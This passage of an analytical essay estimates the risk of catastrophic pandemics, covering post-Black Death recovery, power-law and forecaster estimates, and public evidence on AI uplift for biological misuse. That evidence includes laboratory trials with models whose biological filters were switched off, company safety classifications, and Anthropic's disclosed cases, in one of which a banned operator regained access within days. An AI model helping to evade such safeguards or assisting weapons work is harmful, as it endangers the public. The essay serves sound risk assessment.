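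If each team had ten trained members instead of four, the chance of losing a whole team would fall to about 1 in 1,000, and the country would probably lose none of its 100 teams. Even with teams of four, about 200 of the 400 engineers would survive. That might be enough to keep every waterworks going if they could reorganise before something important broke down, either by travelling or by guiding less experienced staff over the phone. Workers may also stay at home out of fear or to look after sick relatives, which would reduce staffing further.

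Long supply chains add to the danger. If a medicine needs ingredients and equipment from ten suppliers, and each has a 90 per cent chance of staying open, the chance that all ten do is only 35 per cent. Firms hold stocks and can often find substitutes, so the real chance of keeping up production might be much higher. If half the population died, the survivors would also need only about half as much of most things. Still, a medieval village that made its own bread and ploughs depended on far fewer suppliers.

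Like Egypt's canals, power lines, water mains and sewers need nearly as much upkeep for half as many users, so if half the population died, each survivor's share of the work would almost double. Survivors could reduce the work by moving closer together and abandoning part of the network, much as medieval people left remote villages for well-connected towns. That worked over decades, but a modern city can become hard to live in after a few days without water.

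### Advantages that medieval people lacked

Modern medicine could reduce deaths in later waves of a pandemic as well as the first. Europeans had no effective treatment for plague in 1348, and still had none when it returned in 1361 and 1630. Scientists today, who developed COVID-19 vaccines within a year, would have a good chance of developing a vaccine or treatment before a disease returned. If the survivors could still manufacture and distribute it, they might be spared the repeated outbreaks that kept England's population falling for a century. Water treatment and sewers would also protect them from other infections that spread when people are hungry and displaced, as long as enough workers remained to run these systems.

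Modern communication would help people find work and help governments move staff and supplies. After the Black Death, many workers found jobs in other towns even though they had to learn about them by word of mouth. But modern communication would also spread false accusations faster than rumours spread in the fourteenth century, and the massacres of 1348–1350 show how dangerous such accusations can be.

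Modern societies have also written down far more of what they know. Medieval craftsmen wrote down little of their knowledge, yet Europe does not seem to have become less skilled after losing so many of them. Book production per person rose after the plague, even before the printing press. Literacy seems to have increased in England, and the number of universities in Europe grew. This evidence goes some way to easing Beckstead's worry about skills that scientists pass on in person. But a young weaver could learn the trade from any surviving weaver in the region, whereas perhaps only a few dozen people in the world can train someone to build the most advanced machines.

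### What COVID-19 can test

Our World in Data contrasts the downturn of 2020, during COVID-19, with the boom after the Black Death, and infers that survivors no longer gain from other people's deaths. This is probably right, but COVID-19 is weak evidence for it. Although the pandemic struck an industrial world with long supply chains, it killed about 0.3 per cent of humanity. By Weil and Wilde's formula, even a medieval economy would have gained only about 0.2 per cent in income per person from such a loss, far too little to notice during a recession.

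The 2020 downturn also had a different cause. Economies shrank mainly because governments closed businesses and people avoided one another, and most of the missing workers were alive and could return. Lockdowns therefore showed how well societies cope when many people stop work for a few months. Electricity, water and food remained available in most places, which is fairly encouraging. But staff in power stations, warehouses and hospitals kept going to work, and nearly all of them survived.

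Even 0.3 per cent overstates the loss of workers, because most people who died of COVID-19 were old. The Black Death killed large numbers of young adults, as the mass graves at Hereford show. An employer that lost 0.3 per cent of its 1,000 staff would have had to replace three people over nearly four years. Many employers of that size replace more than three people in an ordinary month, as staff retire or change jobs. A pandemic that killed half the population would leave the same employer with 500 vacancies, and every other employer would be trying to hire from the same survivors.

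## What the record implies about the chance of a worse pandemic

No recorded pandemic has killed half of humanity, so we cannot estimate the chance of one by counting past cases. Researchers have instead used the age of our species, the sizes of smaller epidemics and the judgement of forecasters. Their estimates differ enormously, partly because some researchers estimate the chance of extinction and others the chance of a very large death toll.

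### The age of our species

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction from natural causes is the same in every century, and we call it *r*, then:

chance of surviving *n* centuries = (1 − *r*)ⁿ

With a risk of 0.1 per cent per century, the chance of lasting this long is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 13.5 per cent.

| Extinction risk per century | Chance of surviving 2,000 centuries |
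|---|---|
| 1% | about 2 in a billion |
| 0.1% | 13.5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82% |
| 1 in a million | 99.8% |

Our survival practically rules out a constant risk of 1 per cent and is weak evidence against a risk of 0.1 per cent. It gives us almost no basis for choosing between smaller risks.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this reasoning to calculate limits on the risk. If the yearly risk were 1 in 87,000, humanity would be ten times less likely to survive 200,000 years than if the risk were negligible. If it were 1 in 14,000, survival would be a million times less likely. They are therefore fairly confident that the true risk is below about 0.1 per cent per century, and almost certain that it is below about 0.7 per cent. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, some two million years ago,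 lowers the first limit to about 0.01 per cent (1 in 8,700) per century. That step is more debatable, because the genus survived while most of its species died out.

These limits cover asteroids, volcanoes and every other natural danger together, so natural disease can account for only part of them.

Humanity's long survival could make extinction look less likely than it is, because only species that survive can study their past. If many species like ours arose and nearly all soon died out, the few that lasted long enough to develop science might all find a long history of survival, however dangerous their world had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that in a very dangerous world, most species that developed science would have done so quickly. In one of their examples, a species lasts 1,000 years on average and science takes a million years on average to appear. The rare species that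 developed science before dying out would typically have done so after about 1,000 years, so its scientists would find a history much shorter than our 200,000 years. In the team's simplest model, this selection effect raises the limits by less than a factor of two, no matter how slowly science tends to develop.

The reply fails if science always takes a fixed time to develop, say 195,000 years, because then every species with scientists has a long history. The team finds a fixed timetable implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, but this behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This is good evidence that art had no fixed timetable, but weaker evidence that the same is true of writing and science, which appeared only in the last several thousand years.

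How long our extinct relatives survived provides a check on extinction risk that depends much less on our own luck. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The median survival time for human-like species is about 970,000 years, after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. A species that lasts around a million years faces an extinction risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 per century from all causes combined.

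### The rats of Christmas Island

Disease rarely seems to drive a mammal species extinct. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*, a 2013 review, finds only one study that makes an adequate case for disease as the main cause. That study concerns two species of rat on Christmas Island, which covers 135 square kilometres in the Indian Ocean.

Black rats reached Christmas Island by ship in 1899. Residents soon saw sick native rats crawling along the footpaths, and within nine years both native rat species were extinct. Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008), in *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island*, tested 21 museum specimens for a parasite common in black rats. They found its DNA in six, including native rats from the years of the collapse, but in none of the three native rats caught before the black rats arrived. Those three belonged to a different species from the infected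 native rats, however, so the difference may partly reflect species rather than the arrival of black rats.

*Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, a 2024 review, calls the evidence a strong indication but notes that nobody can now test how deadly the parasite was to the extinct animals. For almost all other historical extinctions, museums have no samples from before and after a disease arrived. Disease may have caused some of those extinctions too, so the count of one partly reflects missing evidence.

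The nearest human parallel is the Western Abenaki of north-eastern North America. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites an estimate that they lost 98 per cent of their people after European diseases arrived. Losses on this scale might threaten a species confined to one small island, but humans live on every continent and on thousands of islands.

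### How Ord reaches 1 in 10,000

Ord's estimate for natural pandemics starts from the same evidence. In passages that Thorstad quotes, Ord writes that a natural extinction risk above 0.1 per cent per century is "incompatible" with how long humanity and similar species have lasted. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, humanity would still have had a 13.5 per cent chance of surviving this long, so the claim also depends on the record of similar species. Ord then takes the past risk to be below 1 in 2,000 per century. Pandemics would pose a 1 per cent risk today only if modern conditions had made them at least 20 times as dangerous, which Ord thinks unlikely.

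The steps suggest that the extinction risk is well below 1 per cent, but no calculation leads from there to 1 in 10,000, which is a judgement. Thorstad objects to this gap. He adds that a probability can be 1 in 10 billion or far smaller, so 1 in 10,000 needs a defence even though it sounds modest.

Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 would look high as an estimate of extinction alone. It is about the same as the risk that human-like species faced from all natural causes together, and disease was probably a small part of that. Permanent collapse therefore has to account for much of the figure, as Ord accepts, and the fossil record can't be used to estimate that risk. The survival of cities and states is weak evidence too, because they have existed for only about 50 centuries. Even if the chance of permanent worldwide collapse were 1 per cent per century, they would have had a 60 per cent chance of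 lasting until now.

The other weakness is that the risk may have changed. MichaelA points out in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that Ord lists natural pandemics among future risks for this reason. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, argues that changing conditions and biases in the historical record make the chance of a very large natural pandemic more uncertain than earlier analyses suggested. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that travel could turn a local danger into a global one. But they calculate that for a natural disease to pose a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or 870 if the strictest limit is right.

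### Why a few epidemics dominate the total

The sizes of past epidemics provide more data than a single fact about survival. They follow a *heavy-tailed distribution*, in which rare, very large events account for much of the total harm. Human height is the opposite case, since nobody is ten times as tall as average. One heavy-tailed pattern is a power law:

share of epidemics that kill at least *x* people = (*m* ÷ *x*)^*α*

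Here *m* is the smallest death toll counted, and *α* sets how quickly epidemics become rarer as the death toll rises. If *α* is 0.5, then out of 1,000 epidemics that each kill at least 10,000 people, 100 would kill at least a million, ten would kill at least 100 million, and one would kill at least 10 billion, which is more than the world's population.

The example shows why such a formula needs a cap. Whenever *α* is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite average toll, because deaths grow at least as fast as epidemics become rarer.

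Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied this approach to 72 epidemics between 429 BC and 2020, each with more than 1,000 deaths. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people and the average one 4.9 million. They estimated a tail parameter of 1.62, which is 1 ÷ *α*, so *α* is about 0.62. To respect the cap, they stretched the scale of deaths before fitting the curve:

stretched toll = *L* − *H* × ln((*H* − toll) ÷ (*H* − *L*))

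*L* is the smallest toll and *H* is the world population, 7.7 billion in 2020. The stretching hardly changes the tolls of real epidemics. It turns 150 million deaths into about 151.5 million, but 7 billion into more than 18 billion, and 7.7 billion into infinity. They fitted the power law to the stretched figures and then converted the result back. This gave an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, compared with 13.9 million in the raw data. They conclude that pandemics pose a "potentially existential risk for humanity".

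The average death toll in Cirillo and Taleb's data depends heavily on two plagues. They count 137.5 million deaths from the Black Death, the midpoint of 75 and 200 million, which would be 35 per cent of everyone alive at the time. Muehlhauser traced the 200 million figure to a magazine article about several plague pandemics. They count 62.5 million deaths from the Plague of Justinian, 11 times Muehlhauser's estimate. These two entries make up 57 per cent of all the deaths in the data. Replacing them with Muehlhauser's estimates of 37.7 million and 5.6 million lowers the average from 4.9 million deaths per epidemic to 2.7 million.

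Cirillo and Taleb tested their results by varying every toll by up to 20 per cent and by dropping up to seven epidemics at random. The tail parameter stayed above 1 when they varied the tolls, but 20 per cent is a small allowance for a figure that may be more than three times too high. Even so, a larger correction would have little effect on a simple estimator they also use, which averages the logarithms of the largest tolls. Correcting both plagues would lower the estimate by only about 0.15, well within the standard error of 0.52. Correcting the Black Death's toll would change the average a great deal, but it wouldn't undermine the claim that the tail is heavy.

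### Whether the curve is a power law

*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) shows that a *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve, fits the same 72 epidemics equally well. Like a power law, it is heavy-tailed, but its average is finite and its largest events eventually become rare much faster. Corral simulated 72 log-normal epidemics and found that their statistics looked just like those of the real ones. The power law is a competitive fit only for the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths.

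Corral also found that *α* has no stable value. It is 0.344 for epidemics with more than about 33,000 deaths, and it increases as that cut-off is raised.

Ignoring the cap, an epidemic that kills at least 400,000 people has about a 4 per cent chance of killing at least 4 billion if *α* is 0.344, and about a 0.3 per cent chance if *α* is 0.62. Corral's log-normal curve gives about 0.2 per cent. The value of *α* therefore matters more here than the choice between the two kinds of curve, even though only one of them has an infinite average. All three estimates are extrapolations to a toll about 100 times Muehlhauser's estimate for the Black Death.

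### A record without the Black Death

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues avoided the medieval figures by studying 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, with death tolls for 182 of them. They stopped in 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments ended many later epidemics. They measured *intensity*, or deaths per thousand people in the world per year, and again found a heavy tail, with an *α* of 0.71. The result held when they varied each intensity by up to 50 per cent.

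The 1918 influenza had an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year. If new epidemics keep appearing at the rate they did between 2000 and 2019, Marani and colleagues expect one at least that intense every 400 years on average. The Black Death had an average intensity of about 12, if it killed 9.7 per cent of humanity over eight years. On their curve, an epidemic that intense should occur about every 700 years, but it would have to last eight years to kill the same share of humanity.

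Their best-known result is a 38 per cent chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a lifetime of 100 years. That figure is for a pandemic eight times as intense as COVID-19 was, because they assumed that lockdowns and other measures had prevented seven eighths of the possible deaths. They expect an epidemic with COVID-19's actual intensity every 59 years on average, which gives a lifetime chance of about 82 per cent.

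Simulations give a similar answer. *Global health 2050*, a 2024 report, describes how Madhav and colleagues used historical and biological data to simulate tens of thousands of possible pandemics. Estimates of this kind put the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2 to 3 per cent a year, or one every 33 to 50 years. The agreement is some reason to trust the methods, but only for pandemics of a size we have already seen.

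Marani and colleagues also warn that environmental change may cause new diseases to emerge up to three times as often in the coming decades, which would shorten the interval between pandemics like that of 1918 to 127 years. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* (2025) disputes the premise, calling similar claims by the World Health Organization poorly founded.

### Extending the curve to everyone

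In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extend their curve to a pandemic that kills most of humanity, and estimate that one should occur at least once every 12,000 years. That is a chance of at least 0.8 per cent per century, even though they assume that a vaccine or treatment would become available within a year.

Their formula puts no upper limit on intensity, so they don't need Cirillo and Taleb's stretched scale, but the curve can be extended indefinitely. If we extend it far enough, an epidemic intense enough to kill everyone within a year should occur about once every 16,000 years. At that rate, we would expect about 12 in the 200,000 years our species has existed, and the chance of avoiding them all would be less than 1 in 100,000. Prehistoric people were few and scattered, so they probably had epidemics less often than the world has since 1600. But unless they had them far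 less often, the real curve must fall more steeply than a power law at some intensity beyond those in the data.

In *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, Vasco Grilo shows how little the data restrict estimates of the chance of extinction. Grilo used Marani and colleagues' records, extended to cover 1500 to 2023, and fitted power laws to different numbers of the worst years. The estimated yearly chance of extinction was 0.08 per cent for one choice and about 1 in 10³⁴ when Grilo used only the two worst years.

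The inputs are also doubtful. Grilo assumed that sources from the early sixteenth century recorded only about 6 per cent of epidemic deaths, and scaled up the recorded deaths to match. This implies that about half of humanity died in 1519–1520 and 1545–1548, mostly in the Americas, which cannot be right because only about a tenth of humanity lived there. A commenter who had studied the same records found that a power law with a cut-off fitted them better and made extreme pandemics much less likely. Grilo presented the power law as worth considering, not as correct, and personally guesses that the yearly chance of extinction from a natural pandemic is below 1 in 10 billion.

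### Estimates for deliberate attacks

Millett and Snyder-Beattie used power laws to make a rough estimate of the extinction risk from biological weapons. Earlier studies of terrorism with chemical and biological weapons had found an *α* of about 0.5. Starting from attacks that kill one person, they calculated the share that would kill more than 5 billion:

(1 ÷ 5 billion)^0.5 = 0.000014

"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) assumes that there is one bioterrorist attack a year, and that one in ten attacks killing more than five billion people would lead to extinction. This gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million per year, or about 1 in 7,000 per century. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives about 1 in 20,000 per century. The paper also estimates the risk from research on dangerous pathogens at between 1.6 in 100 million and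 8 in 10 million per year. This estimate assumes that one in 10,000 pandemics resulting from such research would be an existential catastrophe, an assumption the paper calls "somewhat arbitrary".

Hardly any recorded attack has killed more than a few people. The anthrax letters of 2001, perhaps the best-known recent case, killed five. The estimate for terrorism therefore extends a line from a handful of deaths to billions, so a small error in the slope greatly changes the result. If *α* were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the estimated risk would be about nine times lower.

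Thorstad finds little credible support for these numbers, and observes that even the highest published power-law estimate is orders of magnitude below Ord's figure for engineered pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie would agree that the numbers are rough, but they call them conservative because past attacks cannot reflect what future technology might allow. That is a fair reason to think the true risk could be higher, but it relies very little on the historical data.

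### What forecasters think

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. Eighty experts and 89 superforecasters took part. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The Black Death killed about that share, but over eight years, so it may not have qualified.

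The median superforecaster put the chance of a biological catastrophe by 2100 at 1.8 per cent. Engineered pathogens account for 0.8 points of this, which leaves about 1 per cent for natural ones. That 1 per cent seems low compared with the historical record. If the Black Death is the only natural epidemic in 2,000 years to have come near the threshold for a catastrophe, the past rate is about 5 per cent per century, or 4 per cent for the years between the forecast and 2100. In effect, the superforecasters judged that such an event is now about a quarter as likely as it used to be. Antibiotics and vaccines make that plausible, though one event in 20 centuries is too little evidence to estimate any rate well.

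The superforecasters' final median for extinction by an engineered pathogen was 0.01 per cent, which implies that about one engineered catastrophe in 80 would kill everyone. The specialists put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent, slightly higher than the superforecasters' estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity.

An older survey gives higher figures for most of these risks. According to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, participants in a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford gave a median probability of 5 per cent for a natural pandemic that kills more than a billion people before 2100, and 10 per cent for an engineered one. Their medians for extinction were 0.05 per cent from a natural pandemic and 2 per cent from an engineered one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that the survey was informal, and that nobody had tested how well the participants judged probabilities.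 People who attend such a conference may also be more worried than other experts.

Karger and colleagues were puzzled that months of debate, with rewards for persuading others, did so little to bring the tournament's two groups together. On engineered pathogens, the groups moved further apart. They may have stayed apart on this subject partly because they never had the chance to argue about it in detail. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, a summary of the biological forecasts, explains that the organisers feared discussing these questions could spread dangerous information, so they kept them out of the main tournament and asked them in a separate survey at the beginning and end.

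## What is publicly known about AI-enabled biological misuse, and how it compares

The tournament's forecasters gave their estimates in 2022, before AI systems could answer hard biology questions as well as experts do. Researchers have since tried to measure *uplift*, the extra ability a person gains from an AI system beyond what other sources give. The public evidence comes from tests, a few trials, company reports and forecasts, not from attacks. Most of it is about whether someone could cause an epidemic, and very little is about how many people would die in one.

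### What tests of AI systems show

In December 2024 there was little evidence about AI-enabled biological misuse. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, described existing studies as "nascent, often speculative in nature" and criticised their methods.

Fourteen months later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems matched or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, outperformed 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. AI systems can also supply some of the practical know-how that people usually pick up only by working in a laboratory. Governments commissioned the report after a summit in 2023, and over 100 experts contributed to it.

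A high score does not show that a person with the same system could do the work. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on that question as mixed. Earlier studies found little or no uplift, but they were small and tested models that soon became outdated. A more recent study found that models without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless tasks chosen to resemble parts of weapons work.

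Researchers use harmless stand-ins because a realistic experiment might break the law or produce dangerous information. Governments keep some of the relevant data secret, and companies sometimes withhold their results. The public record could therefore make the danger look smaller or larger than it is.

Most tests also examine one system at a time, but AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can now operate some specialised tools trained on biological data. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, warns that the combination may have abilities that tests of either part would miss. Safeguards on the specialised tools lag behind those on general chatbots. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3 per cent had any safeguards.

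### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The largest public test of uplift in a real laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. In a post for METR (2026), which tests AI systems, one of the researchers explains that models had begun to outscore biologists on tests, but nobody knew whether a beginner could use them to do unfamiliar laboratory work.

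*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 153 people. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' biological filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with safety training but no other instruction in laboratory work. They attempted five tasks that together resembled the production of a virus. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group a participant belonged to.

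The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks:

- With AI, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2 per cent).
- With the internet only, 5 of 76 people succeeded (6.6 per cent).

Chance could easily explain the difference, but nine successes are too few to show that AI had no effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, so AI could have been a hindrance or a considerable help.

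Other measures slightly favoured the AI group. In one core task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. When they combined the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success in a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

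Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The models often gave wrong details, and beginners may not have been able to spot them.

A computer-based study had a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised beginners' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. It describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold, which is still a large effect. AI made no clear difference on one set of long written answers about virology, where the group without it scored slightly higher.

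The two studies are compatible if AI helps people much more with answering questions than with practical laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, therefore defines real uplift by what people become able to do. Staff with no laboratory experience attempted a routine exercise with bacteria, and an instrument checked whether they had succeeded.

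The Active Site trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks. It is weaker evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026 or people who practise for a year, and it does not show how much AI helps trained scientists. Bengio and colleagues note that experts still disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled people faster or enables unskilled people to do new things.

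### How AI companies classify their models

The leading companies test new models before release and apply extra safeguards when a model might pass a danger threshold. Bengio and colleagues describe how three of them first did this for biology in 2025. OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability", meaning they could make existing routes to severe harm easier. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, which has stricter protections than it had used before. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

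These decisions were precautionary. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that its models had reached the threshold, and Anthropic said only that it could not rule out that its own had. The three classifications are therefore not separate demonstrations of danger.

Anthropic's assessment of a 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, was firmer. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the assessment, the company thinks the model has probably crossed the lower of its two thresholds. That threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training produce and use known chemical or biological weapons that might cause catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapon. Anthropic nevertheless called the remaining risk of catastrophe, given its safeguards, "very low but not negligible".

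Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar change for users who already have scientific training. Tests in 2025 showed that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were well short of being able to meaningfully help such people with dangerous research. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance about its newest models. It therefore released Claude Fable 5 with filters that restrict a wide range of biological questions, including some that legitimate researchers ask.

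Anthropic's risk report lists several layers of protection: filters that check conversations as they happen, later monitoring of stored conversations, limits on who can get exemptions, rewards for people who report weaknesses, investigations of suspicious users, and security against theft of the model. Several layers are better than one because a request that gets past the first may still trigger the second. But Bengio and colleagues warn that developers have not thoroughly tested many safeguards, and protections are much harder to maintain on models that anyone can download.

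Other safeguards do not depend on AI companies. Firms that make synthetic DNA can check their customers and orders, and health agencies can better monitor infectious disease. Drugs that work against many viruses would also help, as would the cleaner indoor air that Ord hopes for.

### The five cases Anthropic disclosed

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support developing biological weapons. It said that, as far as it knew, no private company had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries involved, and said it was not accusing the scientists of intending harm.

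Two cases involved research to alter viruses. In one, Anthropic's filters blocked requests for help with a grant application for work at a military institute. The company banned the accounts behind the requests, but the operator regained access within days. In the other, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters limited the researcher to the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that these models gave limited help, mainly with data analysis and planning.

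In the third case, Claude drafted a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. The project aimed to understand how to weaken a virus, knowledge that could help with vaccines but could also be used to cause harm. The last two cases involved toxins, which do not spread from person to person and so could not lead to a pandemic. Both projects had largely medical aims.

Commentators soon described the cases in stronger terms than Anthropic had. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina introduces them as evidence that "some people are already trying to use AI to do harm". Some of the users may have been doing so, but Anthropic did not claim to know that. It called the cases "evidence not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude", but of dual-use research (work that could be used for good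 or harm) linked to states that worry the company.

Anthropic chose notable cases, so they are a poor guide to how common such work is. A search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions gives a better idea. It found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science, though some could have had harmful uses. Outsiders cannot check these judgements because Anthropic withheld the details needed to do so.

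The people in all five cases were working scientists, whereas the laboratory trial tested beginners, so its reassuring result is weak evidence about the kind of user Anthropic describes. The disclosures also give no reason to think that beginners are close to producing weapons. Anthropic concludes that filters cannot reliably distinguish trained users with good intentions from those with bad ones, and that companies should offer their most advanced biological abilities only to people whose identity and institution they have checked.

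### The debate over AI-designed viruses

In August 2026 a team at Stanford University reported that it had used AI to design a virus not found in nature. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, call this a first for the technology. Bengio and colleagues had already described similar work in February, noting that the virus infects bacteria, not people. Such an experiment shows that AI can help design a working virus, but not that it can design one that would cause a human pandemic.

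Several specialists think the danger is rising. Bettelheim and Owens cite researchers from six universities who complain that developers often release new biological models without basic safety checks. They also quote Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who wants the government to review the most powerful models. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) calls for several layers of defence before AI-enabled weapons become "undeniably advanced". In *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, Chivers (2026) reports a Google DeepMind researcher's point that information used to make a vaccine can also help to make a weapon.

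A survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, which Bettelheim and Owens also report, suggests that this concern is widespread. Of more than 100 national security experts, 70 per cent thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop a biological weapon, or will increase it within two to three years. This figure combines both views and doesn't show how large they think the increase is. Someone who thinks the annual chance of an attack has risen from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 could agree with the statement, as could someone who expects a catastrophe next year.

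Other specialists think laboratory skill, materials and existing controls remain the main barriers. Jetelina accepts that AI speeds up reading, planning and design, but says physical laboratory work will remain necessary "for the foreseeable future". In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) names Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, who both have experience of AI and virus design, among the biologists who dismiss the threat. According to Kaelber, sceptics think designing viruses is so hard that AI will add nothing to what the best humans can do, and that producing them takes more expertise than attackers could gather.

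Kaelber, who studies how viruses move between species, rejects both this view and the idea that AI will invent a virus that brings down civilisation. AI tools already beat experts at some design tasks, and they let moderately skilled people do more than they could before. But Kaelber argues that these tools cannot invent entirely new viruses or remove the need for controlled biological supplies. If so, the best defence would be the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses, since it works whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

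Kaelber also doubts that slowing the development of chatbots would do much against biological threats, because the most important design tools are separate, specialised models. Anthropic's cases suggest that general models matter too, at least for planning research and analysing data. The two kinds of model could matter for different parts of the work, and a safeguard on one would leave the other uncovered.

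The sceptics have the better evidence about beginners in 2025. Their prediction that the same barriers will last is less well supported, because design tools and general models keep improving. The alarmed specialists have shown that scientists want to use AI for worrying research and that it can help with some of the work, but not that it has brought anyone close to causing a pandemic.

### What forecasters expect

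The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025, is the largest survey so far of expert views on AI and biological weapons. It gives estimates from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters. The institute mainly asked them how likely it is that people will cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change if AI reached certain abilities, or if companies and governments adopted certain safeguards.

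| Assumption | Median expert estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and checks on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The second estimate is five times the first. By the experts' reckoning, AI could raise the risk from about 1 in 330 a year to 1 in 67. The safeguards in the last row would remove most of the increase caused by AI:

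increase without safeguards: 1.25% − 0.3% = 0.95 points

increase with safeguards: 0.4% − 0.3% = 0.1 points

That is a reduction of about 90%, but it assumes demanding measures. Companies would have to keep their leading models unavailable for download and prevent users from overriding the protections. The major economies would also have to require firms that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to check both customers and orders. The estimate does not cover voluntary or partial versions of these measures.

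The experts had expected AI to take until after 2030 to match the top virologists on the test. A follow-up study, which *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* summarises, found that AI had already done so. Given this result, the experts' conditional estimate implies a 1.5 per cent risk for 2028. But the experts may have pictured a later world in which much else had changed, so their estimate may not apply when the milestone arrives early.

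A second survey gives some reason to doubt the higher figure. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the Active Site trial, before and after they learned its results. The first round took place after AI had passed the virologists' test, but the median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3 per cent. The respondents were different from those in the first survey, and the question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

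Before they knew the results, most respondents expected AI to help beginners a great deal. The median prediction was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists' predictions, 30 and 40 per cent, were the least accurate. Superforecasters predicted 8 and 16 per cent, though the groups were so small that chance could explain some of the difference.

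Respondents changed their risk estimates only modestly after learning the results. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They had misjudged AI's usefulness by a factor of five, but most did not think this mattered much for the chance of an outbreak. That makes sense if they thought most of the risk came from laboratory accidents or from people who were already skilled.

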